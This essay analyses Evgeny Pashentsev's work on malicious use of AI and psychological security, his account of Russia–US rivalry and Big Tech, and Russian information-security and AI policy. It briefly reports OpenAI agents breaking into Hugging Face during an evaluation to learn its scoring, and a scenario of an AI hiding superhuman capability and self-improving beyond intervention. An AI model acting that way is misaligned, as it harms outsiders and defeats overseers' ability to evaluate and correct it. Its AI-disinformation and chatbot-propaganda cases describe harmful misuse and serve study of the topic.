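# Evgeny Pashentsev's view of AI risk in great-power rivalry, and its Russian policy context

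## Who Pashentsev is and what he means by malicious use of AI

Evgeny Pashentsev is a Russian historian and security scholar who holds posts at the Diplomatic Academy of the Russian Foreign Ministry, in Moscow, and at St Petersburg State University. He studies how people can use artificial intelligence (AI) to manipulate and destabilise societies by damaging the state of mind of whole populations, and how this affects relations between states. He places that danger within the conflict between Russia and the West, and he counts the largest American technology companies among its causes. The Russian state has for years treated foreign influence on the public mind as a security matter, and Pashentsev uses some of the same vocabulary.

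### Career and research group

Pashentsev worked in other fields before he turned to AI. His doctorate is in general history, and in 2019, when he published with the political scientist Darya Bazarkina, he was a leading researcher at the Diplomatic Academy and a senior researcher at St Petersburg (Bazarkina and Pashentsev, 2019). He also directs the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting, an association of researchers and consultants that dates from 2002. Its older books cover armies in politics, public relations, terrorism, Hugo Chávez and psychological warfare, by which Pashentsev means deliberate and often hidden attacks on an adversary's public consciousness. He studies AI as a new instrument within a subject he already worked on.

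Pashentsev says in *Experts on the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that he first raised the malicious use of AI (MUAI) systematically in November 2018, at a round table at the Foreign Ministry. In 2019 he and colleagues founded Research MUAI, an international group that he coordinates and through which researchers from seven countries later worked together. Its main product is *The Palgrave Handbook of Malicious Use of AI and Psychological Security* (2023), which has 23 contributors from 11 countries. Pashentsev also coordinated the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting's report *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Psychological Security of BRICS Countries* (2024), on the group of states that began with Brazil, Russia, India and China. In that report he calls the handbook the first book in the area.

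He is still active. The Diplomatic Academy of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia lists him as chief researcher at both institutions in *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Communication of the BRICS Countries* (2025), the programme of a conference he chaired that December. The Institute of Philosophy of the Russian Academy of Sciences' *Information letter* (2025) places him in the academy's Center for New Challenges and Threats and lists Research MUAI as organising another conference that October. He also heads a project on BRICS communication that the Russian Science Foundation is funding from 2025 to 2027. But his fullest statements on AI date from 2021 to 2024.

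Pashentsev works for a ministry's academy, and Russian science foundations have paid for much of the research. These ties do not prove that officials write his conclusions. A centre he runs has published several of the reports, so his estimates of the threat have often reached print without an outside publisher.

### The definitions

Pashentsev defines malicious use of AI as intentional antisocial action, whether open or hidden. The perpetrators range from lone criminals to corrupt state institutions and "powerful egoistic interest groups". Because the action must be intentional, the definition excludes most of what engineers call accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice by mistake. The word "antisocial" is harder to apply, because he gives no test for it. When a government floods a rival's networks with false stories, the people who receive them see this as antisocial,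 but its backers may consider it patriotic.

In Pashentsev's account, malicious use of AI threatens psychological security. Pashentsev and Blekanov (2023) start from the American psychologist Abraham Maslow's view that people seek safety, stability and confidence in the future once they have met their bodily needs. At the national level, Pashentsev uses the Russian author Barishpolets's definition of psychological security as the protection of citizens, social groups and the entire population from negative psychological influences. He adds international psychological security, which extends this protection to the system of relations between states. It includes protection against deliberate attempts by governments, companies or other bodies to destabilise that system for competitive advantage, whether temporarily or permanently, locally or globally.

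Maslow described a need that a person feels, but by the end of the chain the concern is protecting a population, or an international order, from influences that somebody has judged negative. The definition does not distinguish between a forged video and an accurate report of a bank's insolvency, either of which can frighten a country.

The Russian idea of information security makes this breadth easier to understand. In English the phrase usually suggests passwords, servers and stolen files. Russian official usage also covers the minds of the population, so content can be a threat just as code can. Suppose a foreign group runs a network of websites that publish machine-written articles attacking the Russian government, but breaks into no computers and steals no data. In the Russian sense, the articles themselves are an information security problem. A Western cybersecurity policy would leave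 them out, although the same Western state might well deal with such a campaign elsewhere, as disinformation or election interference. The Russian edition of the BRICS report, the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting's *Злонамеренное использование ИИ и вызовы информационно-психологической безопасности в странах БРИКС* (2024), links this idea to psychological security in its title, which has "information-psychological security" where the English edition has only "psychological security".

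### Three levels of threat

Pashentsev sorts threats into levels by what the attacker is trying to do to people's minds. Attacks at different levels may use the same technology, and those at the first level may use none.

The first level consists of deliberately distorted pictures of AI, spread for the benefit of antisocial groups. Some exaggerate the dangers, such as horror stories in which robots soon force everyone out of work or workers become the slaves of AI. These stories can slow useful technology and stir up conflict. Others exaggerate the benefits. Promoters who inflate what AI will deliver can mislead investors and governments, and share prices may collapse when the promises fail. In *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Psychological Security*, a Russian International Affairs Council article based on the 2024 report, he anticipates radical movements driven by both fear and hope,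 from "new Luddites" to sects that try to hasten the arrival of a superintelligence.

Readers cannot tell malicious alarm from a sincere warning by its content alone, because Pashentsev issues similar warnings himself. He notes that forecasts of mass unemployment made five to ten years earlier had not come true by 2024, then predicts that unemployment will "sharply worsen" as AI improves and gets cheaper. His 2026 article *BRICS Strategic Communication Is on the Rise*, published by the Russian International Affairs Council, again lists mass unemployment among the risks. By his definition, alarm is malicious only if the speaker distorts the facts on purpose and for an antisocial group's benefit. An investigator would need signs of this from outside the warning itself, such as internal messages that contradict the public claim, or a refusal to correct a forecast after it has failed.

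Pashentsev tends to look at the interests behind claims about AI. He points out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in February 2023 that a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm, and that Altman's warnings grew milder after Microsoft strengthened its position in the company. The timing is suggestive, but Altman may simply have changed his mind. People who profit from a claim are also sometimes right. Pashentsev's own claims would be suspect by the same test, since he is a researcher at a foreign ministry's academy.

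Pashentsev cites a Pew Research Center poll from August 2023 in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 10% were more excited than concerned. He attributes the fear to distrust of the authorities and large companies that direct the technology, and supports this with Gallup figures on falling confidence in American institutions. If he is right, much of the fear would exist without malicious actors, which is a further difficulty for his first level. An official who turned that level into policy would have to guess at motives, and could easily mistake an honest critic of AI for a saboteur.

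At the second level, people do use AI to cause harm, but the public mind is not their main target. Pashentsev lists drone attacks, cyberattacks on infrastructure and the hidden disruption of decision-making. He also cites FraudGPT, a language model that criminals could rent in 2023 from $200 a month to write phishing emails, which trick people into handing over money or passwords. The direct harm is the victim's loss of money, and any wider fear is a by-product.

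His bolder argument draws on a chemistry experiment in which researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reversed the goal of an AI system built to find new drugs, so that it searched for toxic substances. It listed 40,000 in under six hours. Pashentsev thinks it reasonable to suspect that reversing an AI system's goal in the same way could find the most damaging ways to influence a public. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a model can predict how toxic a molecule is and search for more or less toxic ones. But there is no agreed measure of damage to a society's state of mind, and clicks or shares are a poor substitute.

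The third level, which he ranks highest, covers uses of AI designed mainly to cause psychological damage. In May 2023, verified Twitter accounts spread a fake image, apparently made with AI, of an explosion near the Pentagon, and the American stock market dipped briefly before officials denied the story. The example shows an effect on a mass audience, but Pashentsev's definition depends on purpose, and the example does not show who made the image or why.

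Another of his third-level cases fits that level badly. Pashentsev says that in January 2019 people in Gabon mistook a video of President Ali Bongo for a deepfake, a fabricated recording made with AI, and that this mistake caused the failed coup that followed. The trouble came from what people believed about AI, which puts the case closer to his first level.

An attack can move between levels in his scheme. A terrorist drone attack belongs to the second level, even though it spreads panic, but rises to the third if the attackers back it with a broad information campaign. A deepfake that tricks one accountant is on the border between the second and third levels, while one aimed at an electorate belongs to the third. He ranks the third level highest because it could lead to reliable psychological control over an enemy, and an attacker with that control would need the other two levels only as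 support.

### What AI adds to psychological operations

Pashentsev has twice listed the advantages that AI gives to people who run psychological operations and judged which already exist. In 2021 he considered two of eight achieved: the volume of information and the speed of producing and spreading it. By 2024 he considered six of nine achieved. The lists differ, so the totals do not measure progress. The table pairs the items that match.

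| Advantage | Judgement in 2021 | Judgement in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of information | Achieved | Achieved |
| Speed of production and spread | Achieved | Achieved |
| Collecting and processing data | In development | Achieved |
| Predictive analytics | In development | Achieved |
| Support for decisions | In development | Achieved |
| Believability | In development | Not yet in practice |
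| Intellectual and emotional force | In development | Not yet in practice |
| Methods of persuasion | In development | Not listed |
| Teaching people with intelligent systems | Not listed | Achieved |
| Higher thinking through general or strong AI and human enhancement | Not listed | May need breakthroughs |

Of the seven advantages on both lists, Pashentsev counts two as achieved in 2021 and five in 2024. He gives little evidence for either count. In 2021 he described his method as a "qualitative and rather approximate assessment" of open sources and called the conclusion preliminary. For 2024 he refers to his own 2021–23 research project, which had Russian and Vietnamese funding, and adds that the six advantages exceed unaided human ability in many important respects, though not in all. He sets no threshold for counting an advantage as achieved, so another researcher could not check his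 counts by repeating the assessment.

Individual examples do support parts of the list. CounterCloud, an experiment from 2023, used widely available tools to write and publish disinformation automatically for less than $400 a month. It is good evidence that such material could by then be produced cheaply, quickly and in volume. Its creator never released it on the open internet, so it doesn't show whether anybody would have believed the articles. Pashentsev's own verdicts fit that reading, since the two shared items he still held back in 2024 were believability and emotional force, on which a psychological attack most depends.

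### Whether a machine can be malicious

Every threat described so far has a human behind it, and Pashentsev expects this to remain true for some time. He distinguishes two kinds of advanced AI. General AI can do all the tasks a person can, perhaps better and more cheaply. Strong AI also has some equivalent of human consciousness, with desires, intentions and a will of its own. Malice requires a desire to do harm, so in his view narrow and general AI can only be the instruments of malicious people. Strong AI could itself be malicious, especially if it develops under bad conditions and harmful influences.

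In Pashentsev's main scenario, which he calls conservative, narrow AI grows rapidly until 2040 and prepares the way for general AI, but he accepts that general and even strong AI could arrive much sooner. He argues that if general AI became easier to obtain than nuclear weapons were in 1945, somebody would soon direct it to build strong AI, and it would probably succeed quickly. He writes of existential risks and says that people will have to change physically and cognitively to keep control of the technology. In his 2026 article for the Russian International Affairs Council, he still maintained that the threat was "not AI itself" but social conditions and the malicious actors who exploit them.

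Others in Moscow's security circles place the danger earlier than Pashentsev does. Yulia Tseshkovskaya, an advisory board member at the PIR Center think tank, spoke at a seminar recorded in the center's *Artificial Intelligence in the Context of International Security* (2025). She said that during the transition from narrow to general AI, a system might conceal that it had surpassed human intelligence and then improve itself too quickly for people to intervene. Her scenario does not require strong AI in Pashentsev's sense, because a system can hide things or resist interference to finish a task, whether or not it feels anything.

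Pashentsev allows limited room for harm without malice. He imagines a specialised research AI that takes a general goal from humans and produces new knowledge faster than any person could, and he concedes that some of this knowledge could destroy society "even without the participation of malicious actors". The agent incidents of 2026 suggest other ways AI could cause such harm. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. The break-in shows that an AI system can attack outsiders to pursue its own aim before anyone has established that it has desires or consciousness. Pashentsev's three levels do not cover this kind of harm, although the incident does not show that machines can be malicious in his sense.

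## How he connects AI to the conflict between Russia, the United States and NATO

Pashentsev's early work on malicious AI dealt mainly with terrorists. *Artificial Intelligence and New Threats to International Psychological Security* (Bazarkina and Pashentsev, 2019) describes two attacks that terrorists might attempt. In one, they use sentiment analysis, software that detects opinions and emotions in text, to choose victims from social media. A chatbot then poses as someone who shares the victim's politics and invites them to a fake event, where the terrorists kidnap or kill them. In the other, terrorists get hold of a forecasting system like EMBERS, which an American intelligence research agency launched in 2012 to predict protests, epidemics and election results. They kill people where the system expects unrest, then flood the internet with messages in which the government seems to take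 responsibility for the killings.

The two writers thought rivalry between states made such attacks worse, because governments already in conflict are easier to turn against each other. They also thought that hybrid warfare, which mixes military, economic and psychological pressure, had never completely stopped in history. But they did not name an aggressor, and they recommended broad international cooperation.

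### From terrorists to NATO

Pashentsev's emphasis shifted in two steps. Writing about his December 2021 report, he criticised Big Tech, the largest American technology companies, for using AI to serve narrow corporate interests that often conflict with society's. He did not mention NATO, the US-led military alliance, and he still wanted the technologically leading states to cooperate against antisocial actors.

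A year later, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Pashentsev wrote that "NATO's aggressive advance to the East" had provoked the war. Scholars disagree about how far the alliance's growth contributed to it, but Pashentsev treats the question as settled in a single sentence. By saying the war was "provoked", he also shifts blame away from the government that ordered the invasion. His argument about AI does not depend on this claim, because whether NATO was responsible for the war is a separate question from whether it used AI maliciously.

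The same column describes how both sides in the war used AI. Clearview AI, an American company, helped Ukraine identify spies and the dead by comparing faces with a database of 20 billion images. Another American company, Primer, supplied software that transcribed and translated Russian soldiers' conversations. Pashentsev adds that Russia's defence ministry was reviewing its own AI projects and using its experience in Ukraine to improve weapons. He regrets the arms race as a whole.

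Five years earlier he had treated conflict as a general condition of world politics, but by 2024 his position had hardened. In the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting's report on the BRICS countries, he calls NATO the largest expansionist military-political alliance in history and a threat to all mankind, especially given the potential of AI. The chapter on Russia, which he wrote with Bazarkina, refers to "active hybrid warfare against Russia waged by the United States and its allies".

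### The argument in order

Pashentsev starts by arguing that crisis conditions such as war, inequality and economic insecurity make people easier to manipulate, and that rivalry gives governments and private groups more reason to manipulate them. This is plausible, but it applies to every country under strain, including Russia, which is fighting a long war under sanctions.

Pashentsev concludes that Western elites cannot secure the development of AI or counter its malicious use. He cites Gallup's 2023 survey, which put confidence in the American presidency at 26%, the Supreme Court at 27% and Congress at 8%, and points to political division, oligarchy, slow growth and an aggressive foreign policy. He also calls it "logical to assume" that institutions with so little public trust produce malicious actors and increasingly take part in the misuse themselves.

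That inference is weak, and much of the argument rests on it. A poll showing that people distrust Congress does not show that Congress, or anyone else, has used AI to manipulate them. Pashentsev also applies the reasoning unevenly. He takes American distrust of AI as a sign of distrust in the authorities and companies behind it. The chapter on Russia cites a 2022 survey in which only 14% of the Russians who knew what AI was fully trusted it, but its authors draw no such conclusion about Russian institutions.

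Pashentsev also points out that almost every AI start-up depends on Microsoft, Amazon or Google for computing power and for reaching customers. Their platforms also let them influence what people think is important by deciding what they see often (agenda setting). He thinks they use this power unequally and leave poorer countries less protected. In 2019, Facebook removed content 7,960 times in Pakistan after requests from governments, courts and others, but only six times in Morocco, which had the highest figure in Africa. He admits that large technology companies elsewhere raise serious questions too, but considers their global role much smaller.

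Finally, he argues that the war tied these companies to the American state. Microsoft, Oracle, Cisco and many others suspended business in Russia, and some helped Ukraine directly. He concludes from this that the United States has openly subordinated agenda setting to military interests and psychological warfare. He attributes the misuse of AI to "parasites" who fight each other while feeding on a sick society, rather than to a secret plan, so he can blame Western elites without showing that anybody coordinated them.

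### What Big Tech gained from the war

Pashentsev lists five gains that made up for the companies' losses:

1. They avoided a confrontation with states and the public, and need no longer fear that the United Nations or a coalition of governments will limit their independence.
2. They proved themselves a powerful tool against Russia in cyberspace.
3. They became a resource for national security, which makes it harder for the democratic public to criticise them.
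4. They made themselves necessary to any American government that needs information and analysis during the conflict, including against "internal" enemies and "disinformation".
5. They can replace lost Russian sales with military work, and the new Cold War shields risky projects from scrutiny.

The second and fifth gains fit what the companies did and what they could expect to earn. The first and third look less plausible now. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which allows large fines against platforms, came into force in November 2022. Google's usefulness in war did not stop the US Justice Department from pursuing a case against it, in which an American judge ruled in August 2024 that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search.

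As evidence of the fourth gain, Pashentsev cites a lawsuit by Missouri and Louisiana. Documents from the case showed more than fifty federal officials pressing platforms to act against alleged misinformation. The Supreme Court rejected the case in June 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, so it never decided whether the pressure was lawful. The contacts are still good evidence that officials tried to influence what platforms carried, but they concern American speech about American politics and provide little evidence of a campaign against Russia.

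### Biden's order and what followed

According to Pashentsev, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI brought AI companies under "strict state control". The order required developers of models that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health to notify the government during training and share safety test results. In an article for the Russian International Affairs Council, he argues that this rule would cover practically every branch of AI because the technology has both civilian and military uses. He sees the order's use of the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, as a sign of militarisation.

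Pashentsev overstates the order's reach. It set an interim reporting threshold of 10^26 computing operations, more than had been used to train any publicly known model at the time, and it gave officials no power to block a release. His worry about a related proposal has a firmer basis, because that rule did target foreigners. In January 2024 the administration proposed that American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained the most powerful models, which "could be used for malign activity". Pashentsev feared that this vague phrase might eventually be used to shut foreigners out of American computing power.

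President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. By late 2026 the US government was relying on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The companies and the government are close, as Pashentsev predicted, but the agreement was negotiated and is much looser than the control he described. He also never settles who is in charge, writing in some passages that corporate rulers drive Western policy and in others that the state has subordinated the corporations.

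### Testing his cases

The chapter on Russia gives five main cases. Each would count as malicious use of AI in Pashentsev's sense only if it were both intentional and antisocial.

The first case is Google's treatment of RT and Sputnik, two Russian state news outlets. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, said that Google would lower their reports in its search rankings to fight disinformation. He said that he opposed censorship but strongly favoured ranking. RT's editor-in-chief, Margarita Simonyan, replied that Google had found no manipulation of its platform by RT. Software did the ranking, so the case shows a platform's automated power over what millions of people see. The complaint is serious because no violation was proven, but Schmidt announced the change publicly, and readers could still visit both sites. Calling the change malicious assumes that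 RT deserved its place in the results.

The second case is a pair of deepfake videos from 2020 by the American group RepresentUs. In them, Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un tell Americans that they are ruining their own democracy without foreign help. The group wanted viewers to check their voter registration and volunteer at the polls, and each video ended with a statement that the footage was not real. Fox News, CNN and MSNBC were due to carry the advertisement, but it was pulled at the last minute. Bazarkina and Pashentsev class the campaign as a third-level threat, meaning one aimed mainly at people's minds, because it reinforced a stereotype of Russia's leader. Reinforcing the stereotype was a side effect of a campaign that addressed American voters, had a civic purpose and disclosed the fake.

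Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, described how Ukraine had moved its government's digital infrastructure into data centres across Europe, with urgent help from Microsoft and others. The move kept the state running under bombardment, and Microsoft's part in it involved no psychological attack. It does show that a large American company took sides in a war, and a government that relies on Microsoft's products has reason to take that into account.

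General Paul Nakasone, who headed both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, told Sky News in June 2022 that the United States had carried out "offensive, defensive, [and] information operations" in support of Ukraine. This is an official admission that Washington was active in the information conflict, but Nakasone did not mention AI or any company. The report makes that connection by asserting that such operations are impossible without Big Tech. But Cyber Command has its own staff and tools, and nobody can tell what a company contributed without details of a particular operation.

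The fifth case fits the definition best. On 5 June 2023, radio and television stations in several Russian regions broadcast a fake address in which Putin seemed to declare martial law in three regions and announce mobilisation. The chapter identifies the address as a deepfake. Its makers did not label it, and it deceived people about a matter of life and death. The case shows AI used against the Russian public for a hostile purpose, but Bazarkina and Pashentsev do not establish who was responsible, so it cannot support a claim about the United States, NATO or Big Tech.

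Only one of the five examples is a convincing case of malicious AI, and its author is unknown. The other four show a platform's power, a labelled political advertisement, a company choosing a side and a state's military activity. They are much better evidence for Pashentsev's view that American technology has become part of the rivalry with Russia than for his view that the West is using AI to attack Russian minds.

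### Russian and American operations

The main objection to his account is that it has no test for "antisocial", so the label can follow the writer's loyalties. The chapter presents Russia as a target and mentions Russian interference in the 2016 American election only as an accusation by US intelligence. One possible test that does not depend on nationality is whether the people behind a message deceive the public about who is speaking or what happened. The fake Putin address counts as antisocial by that test, and both Russia and the United States have run operations that do too.

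In *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and colleagues found that a propaganda site with ties to Russia published more, on a wider range of subjects, once it began using AI. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones. Publishing more without becoming less persuasive is an advantage for the propagandist, though a survey cannot show that anybody changed a vote.

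Chatbots can also spread Russian claims. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, estimated in 2025 that the pro-Russian Pravda network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read them, but AI systems that search the web may. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by GDI, an organisation that assesses disinformation risk, tested this on subjects that mainstream news hardly covers. Each model gave 128 answers. Claude Sonnet 5, an American model, repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or aligned sites in 70% of its answers, and the French Mistral Large did so in 71%. GDI deliberately chose subjects with little coverage, so the figures do not describe ordinary use. In a 2025 study for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, Alyukov, Makhortykh, Voronovici and colleagues found that chatbots repeated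 Russian disinformation in only 5% of answers, and they also blamed missing coverage. Both results fit poorly with Pashentsev's picture of Western AI as an instrument of Western elites, since Western models repeated Russian claims.

Reports from 2026 indicate that the activity continued, but the evidence about its effects is weaker. NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026) relays a New York Times report that Russia was using AI-generated disinformation before the American elections. The newspaper relied on officials, researchers and intelligence assessments, and the public cannot inspect the classified material. Siskind's *Russia's AI Blueprint Exposes an Authoritarian Playbook* (2026) cites a collection of leaked Russian documents and accuses Russia, China and Iran of sharing methods for corrupting Western elections. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media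 Brands* reports that Russia's hijacking of news brands grew 850% in a year. That figure covers only one tactic and counts cases regardless of whether AI was used.

Vlahčević Lisinski (2026), in *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine*, accuses Russia of using Chinese AI to spread falsehoods about the war. If that is right, technology from China, a BRICS member, is being used in the kind of operation that the BRICS report warns members about. EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026), a monthly survey by European fact-checkers, lists misleading or AI-generated content about Ukrainians forced to the front among the five most widespread false stories in Europe, but does not say who made it.

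There is also evidence of covert American influence operations. In August 2022 the social media analysis company Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Unheard Voice*, a study of covert accounts that had promoted pro-Western views in Central Asia and the Middle East for almost five years. Some of the accounts used AI-generated faces for invented people. Most posts received no more than a handful of likes or shares, and only 19% of the accounts had more than 1,000 followers. Meta later linked the network to individuals associated with the US military. Reuters reported in 2024 that the Pentagon had run a secret campaign from 2020 to 2021 to discredit China's Covid vaccine in the Philippines, using at least 300 fake Twitter accounts. These operations would have given Pashentsev better evidence than the Putin advertisement or Microsoft's data centres, because they involved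 real deception by part of the US government.

More recent American influence is often open. EDMO names the United States and President Trump's MAGA movement among the outside actors who presented French student protests in September 2026 as proof of Europe's collapse. It adds that platforms' algorithms and payments reward polarising content. This supports Pashentsev's concern about commercial platforms, but in EDMO's account the platforms help the European far right, whose parties often hold pro-Russian positions.

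Pashentsev has an answer to the charge of one-sidedness. His report is about threats to the BRICS countries, so it naturally treats Russia as a target. A study of threats to France would not have to list French operations abroad either. He says that he does not idealise the BRICS countries, and accepts that malicious actors inside them could distort their AI systems. He also writes of the militarisation of agenda setting that "similar processes are developing with varying intensity in other countries as well". This is a fair defence of the chapter on Russia, but a weaker one of his introduction, where he compares the West with the rest of the world and concludes that the West is more dangerous. That comparison needs evidence about both sides, and his sentence on similar processes includes no countries or examples.

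## How his argument compares with the 2016 doctrine and the 2019 AI strategy

The Information Security Doctrine of December 2016 covers foreign influence on Russian minds but leaves AI out, while the national AI strategy of October 2019 is mainly a plan for economic growth. Pashentsev's subject combines AI and foreign influence, which Russian law began to address together only in 2026.

### The 2016 doctrine

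President Vladimir Putin approved the *Doctrine of Information Security of the Russian Federation* (President of the Russian Federation, 2016) by decree on 5 December 2016, replacing a version from 2000. The doctrine is, in its opening words, a "system of official views" on national security in the information sphere. It sets out threats and goals, and later laws and decrees give them force. Kamusella (2026), in *The Doctrine of Information Security of the Russian Federation*, points out that such a planning document does not work like a criminal code or a military order.

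Several passages in the 2016 doctrine come close to Pashentsev's argument. The doctrine says that the intelligence services of "certain States" increasingly use information and psychological tools to destabilise other countries, with the help of religious, ethnic and human rights organisations. It describes growing pressure on Russians, especially young people, to abandon "traditional spiritual and moral values", and lists neutralising this pressure as a task of state security. It says that Russian media "often face blatant discrimination abroad" while foreign media publish a growing amount of biased material about Russian policy. It also says that individual states want to use "their technological superiority to dominate the information space".

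The doctrine names none of these states and gives no evidence against them, as one would expect in a statement of official views. Its breadth is more troubling, because it lists human rights organisations alongside foreign intelligence services, so a group that documents police abuse could fall under suspicion without having published anything false. The Finnish researcher Katri Pynnöniemi thought the doctrine reflected the outlook of a "besieged fortress", and noted that it calls for closer monitoring of the Russian part of the internet.

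The economic passages concern a different weakness, Russian industry's heavy reliance on foreign electronics, software and computers. In the drafters' view, this made the country's development depend on other states' geopolitical interests. They proposed developing Russian products and putting them into wide use. Officials now call this aim technological sovereignty, meaning a state's ability to build and run key technology without depending on foreign suppliers.

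The doctrine does not mention AI. It was still in force in August 2026, and the National Security Strategy of 2021 had not replaced it, according to Kamusella. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *The kremlin Is Preparing a New Doctrine of Digital Control* (2026) describes a planned successor that would extend state oversight to AI and define Western digital technology as a systemic threat. The Robert Lansing Institute's *Russia’s digital sovereignty doctrine* traces similar language to Dmitry Gribkov, an aide to the secretary of Russia's Security Council, who spoke about Western phones, email and satellite internet at a conference. Both accounts come from critics of the Kremlin, and the wording may change before it is signed.

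By early December 2026 there was no public sign that Putin had approved the new text. The drafters may be waiting for a new edition of the national security strategy, on which the doctrine is based. The state news agency RIA Novosti reported in November that it would follow in 2027. Putin did hold a meeting in July with the permanent members of the Security Council on threats to information security from new technologies, according to the television channel Zvezda.

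### The AI strategy and its 2024 amendments

Putin approved the AI strategy in Decree 490 of 10 October 2019, and it runs until 2030. It aims to raise living standards, protect national security, and make Russia economically competitive and a leader in AI. Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, led the drafting. Most of the text deals with research, data, hardware, training and the market for AI products.

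Two principles of the 2019 AI strategy are directly relevant to Pashentsev's work. The security principle rules out using AI to harm people or organisations intentionally, and calls for limiting the risk of other bad consequences. The principle of technological sovereignty calls for the necessary degree of Russian independence in AI, mainly by favouring domestic technology. Other principles cover human rights, explainable systems and competition.

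The strategy also warns that creating "strong" AI could have harmful social consequences. It defines strong AI as a system that can handle varied tasks and adapt as a person does. Pashentsev would call much of what this definition covers only general AI, which he considers incapable of malice.

Putin amended the strategy in February 2024, after two years of wartime sanctions and the arrival of ChatGPT. The new text covers large generative models and counts a lack of computing power and restrictions by "unfriendly" states among Russia's difficulties. It also sets numerical targets for 2030:

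- Universities should produce at least 15,500 AI graduates a year, up from about 3,000 in 2022.
- Russian supercomputers used for AI should reach one exaflop, or a billion billion calculations per second, up from 0.073.
- At least 80% of citizens should trust AI, up from 55%.

The trust target gives officials a reason to care what the public thinks of the technology. A campaigner who warns about facial recognition might lower the measured level of trust, which would give officials a further reason to treat an honest warning as a first-level threat in Pashentsev's scheme.

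In their chapter on Russia in the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting's 2024 report, Pashentsev and Bazarkina cite the strategy's ban on using AI to cause intentional harm. The ban resembles Pashentsev's definition of malicious use, since both depend on intent. But they also write that Russia gives priority to second-level threats, such as cyberattacks on infrastructure, which do not mainly target the public mind. Pashentsev ranks direct attacks on the public mind higher, so by his own account the state has not adopted his order of priorities.

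That is surprising given how much of Russia's doctrine concerns psychological influence. One explanation is that Russian officials already had media law and internet controls for dealing with influence, and at first thought of AI mostly as an industry.

### Where they agree and where they part

The table compares Pashentsev's main claims with the two official documents.

| Claim | Official documents | Pashentsev |
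|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers use psychological influence to destabilise Russia | In the doctrine, without naming a state | Yes, and he names the United States and its allies |
| Technological leaders seek to dominate information | In the doctrine, about states | Yes, about states and companies |
| Russian media suffer discrimination abroad | In the doctrine | Yes, with Google's ranking of RT as an example |
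| Dependence on foreign technology is dangerous | In both | Yes, especially dependence on American computing power |
| Traditional values need protection | In the doctrine | Not part of his definition of psychological security |
| AI gives attackers new psychological methods | Not in the doctrine; the strategy has only a general ban on intentional harm | His central claim, divided into three levels |
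| Private wealth and corporate power are a source of the threat | In neither | Yes |

Pashentsev is closest to official policy in presenting Russia as the target of technologically stronger opponents. He mainly adds an account of how an attack might work. The doctrine says that hostile influence is growing, but it doesn't help officials distinguish a forged speech from a cyberattack or an inflated claim about AI. His three levels separate these, although some of his own cases fit them badly.

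He also differs from the doctrine on who might be doing the manipulating. In his introduction to the report by the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting, he links the destabilisation of minds to a struggle to redistribute the world's assets among a "very narrow circle of superrich". His list of perpetrators includes corrupt state institutions, and he does not exempt Russian ones. In the doctrine, the internal enemies are extremists, terrorists and criminals, and the state is the protector.

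One of his historical examples shows the difference more clearly. Pashentsev writes that manipulation of the public consciousness ensured Hitler's victory in the Reichstag elections of 1933. Although this leaves out the arrests and street violence that also helped the Nazis, it is a case of rulers manipulating their own people. Pashentsev directs most of his criticism of elites at the West, but the same concern, applied consistently, would extend to the Russian government, which dominates national television and punishes its critics.

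The difference on privacy is less obvious, because the doctrine includes it among citizens' constitutional rights. But the drafters treat violations as a form of computer crime, while Pashentsev's concern for privacy is part of a wider distrust of powerful interests, and his definition could cover a state agency that used citizens' data against them. In practice, Russia has reduced privacy through a package of laws from 2016 that, as Kamusella notes, made telecommunications companies store more of their customers' communications and gave the state more ways to access them.

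### The 2026 proposal to restrict foreign AI

The Ministry of Digital Development held a public consultation on a draft AI law from 18 March to 15 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Development opened consultation on draft Law*. The draft would have let the authorities prohibit or restrict "cross-border" AI in cases that other legislation specified. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Proposes Restrictions on Foreign AI Models Like ChatGPT and Gemini* reports that RIA Novosti understood this to cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because they send users' questions and conversations abroad. Osborn, writing for Reuters, quoted the ministry's claim that the rules would help protect citizens from "covert manipulation and discriminatory algorithms".

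Some restriction is defensible on security grounds. A civil servant who pastes a confidential draft into a foreign chatbot gives it to a company under another state's laws. The developer can also change how the chatbot answers political questions, and users may never notice. This second risk is close to Pashentsev's concern, although the ministry gave no example of a foreign developer doing this to Russians.

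Russian companies objected that the draft would raise their costs, delay products and drive development abroad. They also said that no Russian model met the draft's strictest conditions, since all of them used foreign components and open datasets. The government gave way on much of this in June. Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026) describes a text cut from 21 articles to 13, without the power to ban foreign models or the requirement to train only on Russian data. Experts had warned that a ban would shut down Russian services built on foreign open models such as China's DeepSeek.

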